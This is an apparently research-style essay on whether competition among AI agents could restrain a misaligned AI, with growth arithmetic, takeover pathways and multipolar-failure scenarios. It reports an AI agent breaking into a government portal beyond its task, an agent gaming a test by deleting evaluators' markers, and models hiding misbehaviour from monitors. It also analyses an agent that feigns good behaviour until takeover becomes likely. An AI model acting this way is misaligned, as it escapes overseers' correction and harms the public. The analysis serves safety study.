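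The growth-advantage formula shows how fast the agent would have to grow. Let R be the ratio of the agent's resources to everyone else's. An agent with 0.1% of an economy has an R of 1/999, and an agent with half of it has an R of 1. To get from 0.1% to half, ln R has to rise by ln 999, or about 6.9. This takes

6.9 / s years

if the yearly growth advantage s stays the same. The table gives s in points, so 5 points means that s is 0.05.

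| Yearly growth advantage | Example | From 0.1% to half | From half to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | The agent gains 5% a year on everyone else | 138 years | 92 years |
| 29 points | The agent's resources quadruple each year while everyone else's triple | 24 years | 16 years |
| 70 points | The agent's resources double each year relative to everyone else's | 10 years | 7 years |

The 29-point advantage is the actual gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

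The gap in revenue growth was even wider. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, an advantage of roughly 100 log points. But a company that started with $50 billion in revenue and grew tenfold every year would overtake today's entire world economy in less than four years, so growth like that has to slow down soon unless the whole economy changes.

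How long an advantage lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose an agent starts with 0.1% of the economy and a 70-point advantage, but imitation by rivals halves that advantage every year. The yearly gains in ln R are 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and so on, which add up to 1.4, so the agent's share never rises above about 0.4%.

### Earning money

AI agents already do a lot of paid work, but they don't receive the pay. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace points out that the income from an AI system's work will probably go to its owners, so the system would have little chance to build up power gradually. It could keep the income only if it paid for its own servers.

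Even then, competition would limit its earnings. Suppose an agent earns $1.20 each month for every $1 it spends on computing, and spends all its income on running more copies. The number of copies grows about ninefold in a year. If rivals with similar models push its income down to $1.02, the number grows by only 27%. Such pressure is already strong. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

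An honest agent could earn the same margin, so a misaligned one would need some other advantage. It might reinvest all its profit while other agents' owners spend some of theirs. With a monthly margin of 10%, an agent that reinvests everything grows 56 log points a year faster than rivals that reinvest half, enough to raise its share of their combined resources from 0.1% to half in about 12 years. With a margin of 2%, the advantage is only 12 log points and the same rise takes 58 years. Markets may favor patient agents, as Blume and Easley found, but fierce competition leaves those agents with less profit to reinvest.

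Agents have become much better at running businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a version of the AI model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claude was offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

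By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could do much better than the AI running the vending machine at Anthropic. Fortune also reports that agents now hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections. But Petersson has a stake in these projects, and agents still make strange mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an account of an AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and, when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

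These businesses are better evidence that an agent can do a manager's job than that it could cover its own costs. Andon Labs itself opened the shop and the café. An agent supporting itself would have to find the starting capital, then pay for rent, wages and computing from sales. It could grow only if it had money left over to run more copies of itself.

### Control that owners hand over

An agent can also control resources that legally belong to someone else. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco to test how an AI would perform running the entire operation, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A large company could give an AI control of far more resources than a single shop has.

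Competition probably encourages this, as Hendrycks fears, but agents also compete for their owners' trust. Grace argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because nobody can verify what they value. They can also be gullible. In an earlier experiment in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, people quickly manipulated an AI running a vending machine. Grace still sees a risk that AI systems could persuade people to give them power, for example by claiming to be a suffering minority.

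A misaligned agent that gained control of one large company's computers would suddenly have a much larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. With a 5-point advantage, an agent that went from 0.1% to 25% overnight would then need 22 years to reach half, instead of 138. With a 70-point advantage, it would need less than two years.

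Concentration also makes it easier for people to act, since a handful of owners could shut down most of the computers. The leading AI companies rely partly on computers owned by others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world had about 16 million in operation, so an AI that took over all three companies would still have had less than a quarter of the total.

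For now, the surest way for an AI lineage to grow is to please customers, because its developer then buys computers to run more copies. A misaligned AI that hid its goals would benefit from this without stealing anything. But most of those copies would spend their time on customers' work. If a lineage had 5% of the world's computing power and secretly diverted 1% of that, it would have only 0.05% of the world's total for its own projects. Diverting more would make it less useful to customers and easier to catch.

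### Theft and fraud

Stealing is another way to gain a lot at once, and AI has made some of the tools cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Without human help, it built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the weaknesses by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The attacks could have copied files from the computer of anyone who visited one of the model's web pages with a vulnerable browser. The researchers ran the test offline, and it doesn't show that the model could have made money from stolen files or escaped detection.

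Many attackers can exploit the same security weakness, so each has little reason to leave anything to steal later, as in an open-access fishery. Once a fix reaches users, none of the attackers can keep using that weakness to make money. Banks and software companies can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Theft is hard to keep up at a growing scale. An agent that stole $1 billion this year and doubled its takings every year would be stealing about $1 trillion a year within a decade. Long before then, its victims would have good reason to unite against it. Theft therefore seems more useful for raising starting capital, or for one sudden seizure of computers or weapons, than for gradually outgrowing the economy.

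### Copies need chips

People need about two decades to raise and educate a new worker, while an AI system can start another copy in minutes. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they all used cheap models. That is an upper bound, but it shows how quickly AI labour could grow compared with human labour. Fast copying gives a misaligned agent no advantage over other AI agents, though, because they are just as easy to copy.

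All those copies need chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold and capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. At these rates, an AI lineage that only doubled its computing capacity each year would have a shrinking share of the total.

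Suppose an escaped lineage starts with 1,000 of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents and grows fivefold a year while the rest grows 2.6-fold. Its growth advantage is about 65 log points a year, so it needs roughly 15 years to reach half of the total. It would also have to compete for chips. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Even a lineage with plenty of money might only bid up the price of chips that its rivals also wanted.

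### AI that improves AI

A lineage could partly offset this shortage by using each chip more efficiently. If better AI helps produce better AI, the lineage's advantage might also grow over time.

The best current evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

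Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. A model's overall capability depends on both the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn require both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that

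rate of improvement = constant × √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that it may really take about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra says that if this speed-up keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. But labour cannot easily replace computing. Under the same square-root relationship, a hundred times as much labour would speed up the discovery of better methods only tenfold.

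Some tasks may be even harder to replace. Thomas Kwa considers the case where research also requires work other than coding, and faster coding can't make up for it. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this analysis.

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show a growth advantage over rivals. If OpenAI and Google speed up equally, Anthropic gains no advantage over them. A misaligned model that did most of a company's research might still benefit, because it could try to give its successors its own goals.

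### The dispute over local takeoff

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could quickly go from being a small part of the world to overpowering the rest of it. Hanson calls this a local takeoff because the growth would be concentrated in one place.

Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next one. Human culture has produced better tools but has not changed the basic design of the brain. Yudkowsky also notes that people have vastly more power than chimpanzees despite having fairly similar brains, which he takes as a sign that a few design changes can matter enormously. A project that found those changes first might get far ahead before anyone could copy it.

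Hanson thinks intelligence depends on many tools and a lot of knowledge, which many organisations build up through small innovations. Companies already use better tools to make better tools, but competitors copy them, and suppliers and customers share in the gains. Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubts that one small project could outgrow everyone else combined.

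They disagree mainly about how large innovations are and how long inventors can keep rivals from copying them. To go from 0.1% of an economy to half, a project would need about 73 innovations that each increased its resources by 10% and that no rival copied. If each innovation doubled its resources, the project would need only ten.

The evidence since 2008 partly supports each of them. The same general learning methods have worked for writing, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can produce large advances. But developers needed huge amounts of human writing and computing power to make these methods work, and several companies have stayed close in capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

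That looks more like the world Hanson describes, although the test Yudkowsky has in mind comes when AI does nearly all the research. Knowledge might also leak less then. Researchers now take what they know with them when they change jobs, but a company whose AI agents did the research would have few employees for rivals to hire.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a slower and more peaceful way to dominate. It starts from the idea that economic output could be used to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to build still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

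The essay illustrates the idea with an economy whose size at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its starting size and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. The economy grows at a rate of k × Y, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start at 1.1 and 1. After five years, the leader is 22% larger. After nine years, it is eleven times as large. Soon after that the formula gives an infinite economy, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over.

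Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. If the leader had 25% of world output, the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

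Forethought finds imitation a more convincing objection. Other countries can take apart a robot or train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. An AI developer can make copying harder by refusing to sell, but then it loses income and customers to its competitors. A misaligned AI would face the same trade-off, since selling more work would earn it more money but also give its rivals more to learn from.

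A breakaway group would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equal traders cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep people or AI agents from joining. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome that fear, and copies of one AI model might find it easier to share an ideology or make such commitments.

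A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim unowned resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Rivals that later matched the leader's technology could find nothing left to claim.

Forethought thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Then, before a competitor caught up, it would have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else had. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that the doubling time just after human-level AI would be about a year,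 and at that pace the company would need almost nine years. Forethought adds in a later note that faster doubling becomes more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly.

Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, because factories that can build robots can also build weapons, and the company would have to prevent this too. An AI working secretly inside the company would face the same problem.

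### Corporations as a comparison

Katja Grace argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe, if sound, would also apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. They cause serious problems, but people have mostly kept them under control. Anyone who expects AI to be different should therefore explain which difference matters.

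She also doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could get far ahead on its own. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Most of a modern person's power comes from technology that society has built up and sells to anyone who can pay. An AI would probably do better by trading for that technology than by developing its own. Grace adds that feedback loops can be slow, since technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries.

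The comparison with corporations faces good objections. Corporations consist of people, who can quit, refuse orders or talk to journalists. They can't copy their best employee a million times, and they become harder to coordinate as they grow. An AI lineage might have none of these limits. Corporations also haven't always stayed under control. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Governments, which are larger and more powerful than companies, have done far worse things.

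Grace's point about a single smart AI is also weaker when applied to a very large group of them, because a hundred thousand copies would be closer to a large project like the Manhattan Project than to one brilliant person like von Neumann.

She makes another point, which also applies to groups: a misaligned AI would face people who had the best available AI tools, so its advantage might be small. This depends on whether the tools are trustworthy. If the best ones belonged to the same lineage as the misaligned agent, the people relying on them might be much weaker than they thought.

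## Can selection act before the damage is done?

A misaligned AI agent can do permanent harm even while it is losing to its rivals. Under selection, a destructive type of agent has to lose customers, money or copies before a better-behaved type can replace it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the destructive type loses the competition before it does irreversible damage.

Suppose a destructive type of agent cuts a shared resource by 20% a year, and the resource can't recover once it falls below a tenth of its original size. The resource would reach that point in just over ten years. In the first section's example, the careful type started outnumbered a thousand to one and needed 69 generations to match the destructive type's numbers. That would take about 17 years even with a new generation every three months. To catch up within ten years at that rate, the careful type would need a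 growth advantage of about 17% instead of 10%, and half the agents would still be destructive at that point.

The example makes it easier for selection to work, because the careful type has an advantage from the start. The hungry microbes, by contrast, outgrew their rivals until the resource ran short.

Selection works much better when people can undo the damage. If an agent wipes a firm's files, the firm can restore a backup and change supplier. A slow correction then costs money but causes no permanent loss.

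### How long displacement takes

Random shocks can make the wait longer than the growth-advantage formula suggests. If z is the initial ratio of the best-growing type to its rival, and s its average growth advantage, Lo and Zhao's lower bound on the average time to draw level is

ln(1/z) / s generations

This is a lower bound because growth is uneven. A shock that hits the rival harder can carry the best-growing type well past the rival in a single generation. So by the time the best-growing type catches up, its average gain on the rival is more than ln(1/z), and a larger gain takes longer at the same average rate.

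Selection takes a very long time when the advantage is small. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping, the fastest-growing lineage had 20% helpful copies. A lineage with 5% helpful copies grows 1.3% more slowly per generation on average. If the 20% lineage starts with a thousandth as many copies as the 5% lineage, it needs at least about 540 generations to catch up, or 135 years at three months per generation.

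For much of that time, an observer could hardly tell which lineage was winning. A steady advantage grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of that number, so in this example luck outweighs the advantage for roughly the first 230 generations. During long periods without a shock, the less helpful lineage pulls ahead.

Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when people stop controlling which AI systems get copied. They started with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from completely selfish to completely helpful. For 40 generations, people penalised selfish behaviour by 30% and gave a 10% reward that favoured helpful copies. Then the penalties and rewards stopped, leaving only the help that people give after shocks.

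In three versions of the simulation, selection favoured helpful shares of 48%, 38% and 20% in the long run. The average share took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come within 5 percentage points of these values, depending on the version. With 50 AI generations to each human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations.

These figures show how quickly helpfulness declined, because human control had left the AI population more helpful than selection alone would keep it. The helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations after control ended, so slow selection protected people for a while. But in one version the share was heading for 20%, which was too low for people, who needed at least a third of the copies to be helpful. Anyone who checked after one human generation would have found a helpful AI population and might have concluded that controls were no longer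 necessary.

### Good behaviour can also disappear quickly

Helpful behaviour disappears faster if people don't favour it at all. Suppose helping uses 5% of a copy's resources, and people are equally likely to restore helpful and selfish copies after a shock. The ratio of helpful to selfish copies then falls by 5% in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its original value.

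The decline is easy to miss at first. If 99% of the copies start out helpful, 88% are helpful after 50 generations, 37% after 100, and 4% after 150.

The outcome depends heavily on when people start rewarding helpfulness. If they start before control ends, helpful types can avoid losing ground. If they wait until 50 generations after control ends and then give helpful copies a 1% advantage, those copies need about 256 generations to recover their original share of the population. Selection also can't bring back a type that has died out, so somebody would have to build it again.

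In the worst case, human control has favoured copies that merely look helpful to evaluators. Harmful behaviour can then appear as soon as control ends, without any change in the population, so people would have no time to react even if selection were very slow.

### Learning is faster than selection

AI agents can learn, so they don't have to wait for selection to improve their behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population might respond when its environment changes.

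Under Darwinian evolution, agents keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population improves only as better types outgrow worse ones. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, an agent also creates several variants of its own behaviour and continues learning from the one that an evaluator rates best. It can decide how many variants to try.

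In one example, agents choose between two actions, and the chance that the first one succeeds rises from 40% to 60%. As in the earlier model of rules and tasks, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its copies choosing an action matches how often that action succeeds. At the start, one agent in 10,000 is already in a lineage with the right mixture. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and each variant closes a random share of it, up to half. The table shows how long the population takes to cut the growth it loses to poor adaptation by 99%.

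| Type of evolution | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right type is rare at first. With a growth advantage of about 8%, it needs roughly 114 generations to become as common as its competitors. Learners don't have to wait for a rare type to spread.

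This ranking isn't guaranteed. If learning closes a share λ of the gap in each generation, and the adapted type has an initial growth advantage of s, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run when

λ > 1 − e⁻ˢ

In the example, λ must exceed 7.8%. Agent-directed evolution then ranks first because the search for better variants adds to what learning achieves.

Fast learning could help the case for restraint, since an agent might learn to protect its resource base before it went bankrupt, but only if it learns the right thing. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly rewards a mixture of 50% instead of 60%. The agent moves towards the wrong mixture as fast as it would have moved towards the right one, closing nine-tenths of the gap in about six generations. Its test scores keep improving as it moves, and trying more variants gets it there sooner.

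Natural selection can eventually correct this mistake, because it depends on which agents multiply, not on their scores. However, the correctly adapted lineage now has an advantage of only 2%. Starting from one agent in 10,000, it needs roughly 450 generations to become as numerous as its rival. If the evaluator's target is 55%, half as far off, the correction takes about four times as long.

Something like this has happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system in which coding agents modify themselves. Lo and Zhao describe one of its agents that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers evaluators used to detect it.

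Even then, the "right" behaviour in this model is only the behaviour that makes a lineage multiply fastest. When agents share a resource, that may mean overusing it.

AI agents that design their successors could make selection even harder to rely on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a branching tree of programs in which each program designs the next ones and people decide how much computing power to give them. A descendant may have little in common with its parent, so long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does.

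For example, suppose program A and its descendants double their numbers in every generation. Program B's line stays the same size for three generations, then finds a better design and quadruples in each generation after that. After three generations A's line is eight times as large as B's, but after six the two lines are equal, and from then on B's is larger. People who watched only the first three generations would probably pick the wrong program.

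Harris shows that the average fitness in such a tree doesn't have to rise. It does approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Even then, a very fit population can be catastrophic for people if the harm that AI can do to them has no limit.

### Would AI agents evolve much at all?

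Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that competition alone produces very little evolution. Bad companies go bankrupt, but a company that splits off from a good one may not resemble it closely, since the chief executive can't be in both. Complex adaptations need traits that pass reliably through many generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, whereas corporations have had ten generations at most.

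Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Short-lived stars disappear, so people are more likely to see long-lived ones, but this doesn't make future stars last longer. People design most of what makes a good company work, and bankruptcy then removes some of the designs that failed.

AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than companies do. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly and replace millions of copies at once. But exact copying also removes the variation that selection needs. Yudkowsky similarly argues that tiny self-copying machines would hardly evolve if their makers encrypted the instructions so that any error scrambled them. Shulman suggests that the members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted before their values drifted, which would have a similar effect.

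New variants come mostly from developers training new models and from people or AI systems rewriting an agent's instructions. Selection can work quickly on these variants, as it did on the rewritten prompts in the arithmetic market. That result also fits Yudkowsky's account of companies, since an intelligent author wrote the prompts and bankruptcy only determined which ones survived.

It is less clear how reliably restraint would pass from one model to the next, because a new training run can change almost anything. Selection is also unlikely to build up a complex set of restraints from small random changes within ten years, because at three months to a year per generation that allows only 10 to 40 generations.

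However, selection can remove a restraint much more quickly. An animal's caution about poisonous food took a very long time to evolve, but one mutation might disable it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them from multiplying. If the circuit fails in one machine and its copies inherit the fault, they can spread out of control after a single step of selection. An AI agent that lost whatever stopped it from copying itself could do the same.

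Selection can also stop if the winner doesn't die. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the whole Earth. The machines would be durable and have no material left to build new ones, so a better-behaved type could not spread. Yudkowsky thinks the sun might die before another generation had passed.

### Agents that see selection coming

An agent that understands selection could avoid destructive behaviour before the agent fails. If it predicts that overfishing will empty a lake it owns, it can catch less this year. This incentive can work much faster than selection, which removes careless rivals only once they go bankrupt. But it is far from reliable, as the agents that drained their shared electricity reserve showed.

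Better foresight could also make restraint temporary. Suppose a misaligned agent earns 1 unit a year as long as it behaves well, and values next year's income at 95% of this year's. Behaving well forever is then worth 20 units. It could instead try to seize control, which is worth 100 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent therefore behaves well only while its chance of success is below 20%.

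While a misaligned agent has strong rivals, its chance of succeeding if it turned on people might be 1%. If the rivals disappear or come to depend on the agent, that chance might rise to 30%, and the agent would turn on people without any change in its goals. Its years of good behaviour would show only that its chance of success had been too low until then.

Replacing agents quickly removes bad ones sooner, but it could make this problem worse because each agent has less to lose, like Olson's ruler who expects to fall within the year. If the agent in the example expects a 50% chance of retirement each year and doesn't care about its successors, behaving well is worth only about 2 units to it, so it would attempt a takeover with a 2% chance of success.

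Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that anticipate selection or try to influence the people who judge them. Even without such planning, pressure to behave well can teach an AI to hide misbehaviour. They cite Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models during training for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

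### Faster checks and the Medicare breach

People can stop a harmful agent without waiting for a better one to outcompete it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down in minutes. Customers who have built their business around the agent may need months to switch suppliers. Lawsuits usually take years. Pan Am went bankrupt about two years after the Lockerbie bombing.

All of these are much faster than 69 generations of selection, but each begins only when somebody notices the harm. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password.

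Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
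| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The break-in took about an hour, between four and five in the morning. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company then took about another month to contact Services Australia, and emailed an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours.

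The agent seems to have done little damage. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

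Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

Market pressure could have done little in this case. The agent was running inside OpenAI, so it had no customers to lose, and the victim, Services Australia, was a government agency that hadn't hired it. The agency couldn't sue, complain or warn anyone about a break-in it didn't know had happened. OpenAI could have acted much sooner, but only if it had watched its agents more closely.

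A delay of 83 days could matter far more if an agent kept its access and copied itself. If the number of copies had doubled every week, one copy on 19 June would have become about 3,700 by the time OpenAI sent its email. If monitoring had raised an alarm on the first day, there would have been only one copy to shut down.

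## If competition held every AI in check, would people be safe?

In the 1880s, several European powers were competing for territory in Africa, and none could dominate the rest. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory there, partly to avoid fighting one another. By 1914 they ruled almost the whole continent. Rivalry sometimes protects the weak. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, but its safety depended on being useful to them.

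If competition stopped any AI agent from dominating the others, it would prevent a sudden takeover by a single agent. But a group of agents could still take over. People could also lose their influence slowly, without any takeover, or competing agents could ruin the environment people live in as a side effect.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies start selling software that does most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robot-run manufacturing. Eventually they form a network, which Critch calls the production web, that can operate without any outside firm. Within a few years, they replace almost all their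 workers, who get generous retirement packages.

At first people are pleased, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts that ask whether consumers are worse off find no harm. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The firms no longer need to please people, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

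Critch also describes versions with different details. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries lose ground until they do the same. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes every firm in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group of people who keep walking to a restaurant even if one of them wanders off. Shutting down one firm or fixing its AI would therefore not be enough to change the ending.

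In a much faster version, three AI-run organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five others a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if materials never ran out. To avoid a war, the organisations divide the planet into three sectors and fortify them. None dominates the others, but people have nowhere left to live.

The slower versions assume that firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. But firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers or voters may resist. These delays give people more time to act, but don't by themselves change the direction of competitive pressure.

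### Are the firms already misaligned?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Critch's story could hardly happen if each AI did what its owners wanted. Shareholders want to stay alive, so a faithful AI chief executive would warn its board about the danger and try to arrange a deal with other firms, whose AIs would have the same reason to agree.

Critch replied that boards might tell their AIs to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a firm down. Every board would prefer all firms to slow down together, but none wants to slow down alone. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while knowingly leading it towards death is a central example of misalignment.

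Christiano seems right about that, but his point gives little reason to rely on competition, because the selection argument is supposed to work even when agents are misaligned. In Critch's story, competition is why boards give such agents so much freedom.

Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, expected governments to intervene. A handful of them control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the advisers would warn them of the danger in time. Shulman accepted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a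 single power.

They also disagreed about today's economy. Christiano thought that most of what firms make still ends up as things people want. Critch thought the economy was gradually serving people less well. A firm that raises its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live already serves its share price better than it serves them. Laws and elections limit such damage, but only while people can use them.

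Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier story of Christiano's in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). In that story, AI becomes very good at hitting easily measured targets, such as high profits or few complaints to the police. These targets diverge from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the systems pursuing them.

Hanson argues that this conflicts with economists' research on agents, people paid to act for others. The models in this research often assume perfectly rational agents, yet they usually predict modest losses for the employer. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with clever advisers than with stupid ones.

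In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong points out that advisers sometimes depose monarchs, a failure that economists seldom include in their models. A discussion of the post suggests that a better test is whether advisers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones. If they don't, a wide gap in ability may matter less than Armstrong fears. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a review of the research behind this dispute, finds that economists have rarely modelled agents who are more intelligent than their employers.

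Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including when they can hide their actions and when they can coordinate easily. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident met both conditions. So the economic research gives some reason to doubt that intelligence alone causes disaster, but it doesn't show that employers' losses from agents like these would be small.

### Losing influence slowly

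In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another way people could lose control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, even if its leaders care little about them.

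If AI did the work, fought the wars and produced most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken. People might keep the vote, but they could no longer go on strike or refuse to fight. The losses could also reinforce one another. Rich AI-run firms could pay for lobbying and shape the news, which would make it harder for voters to pass laws limiting those firms.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil revenue can often ignore its citizens, and many do. Norway has remained democratic, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. If the comparison holds, people should strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most of their work, because they may have less power to do so later.

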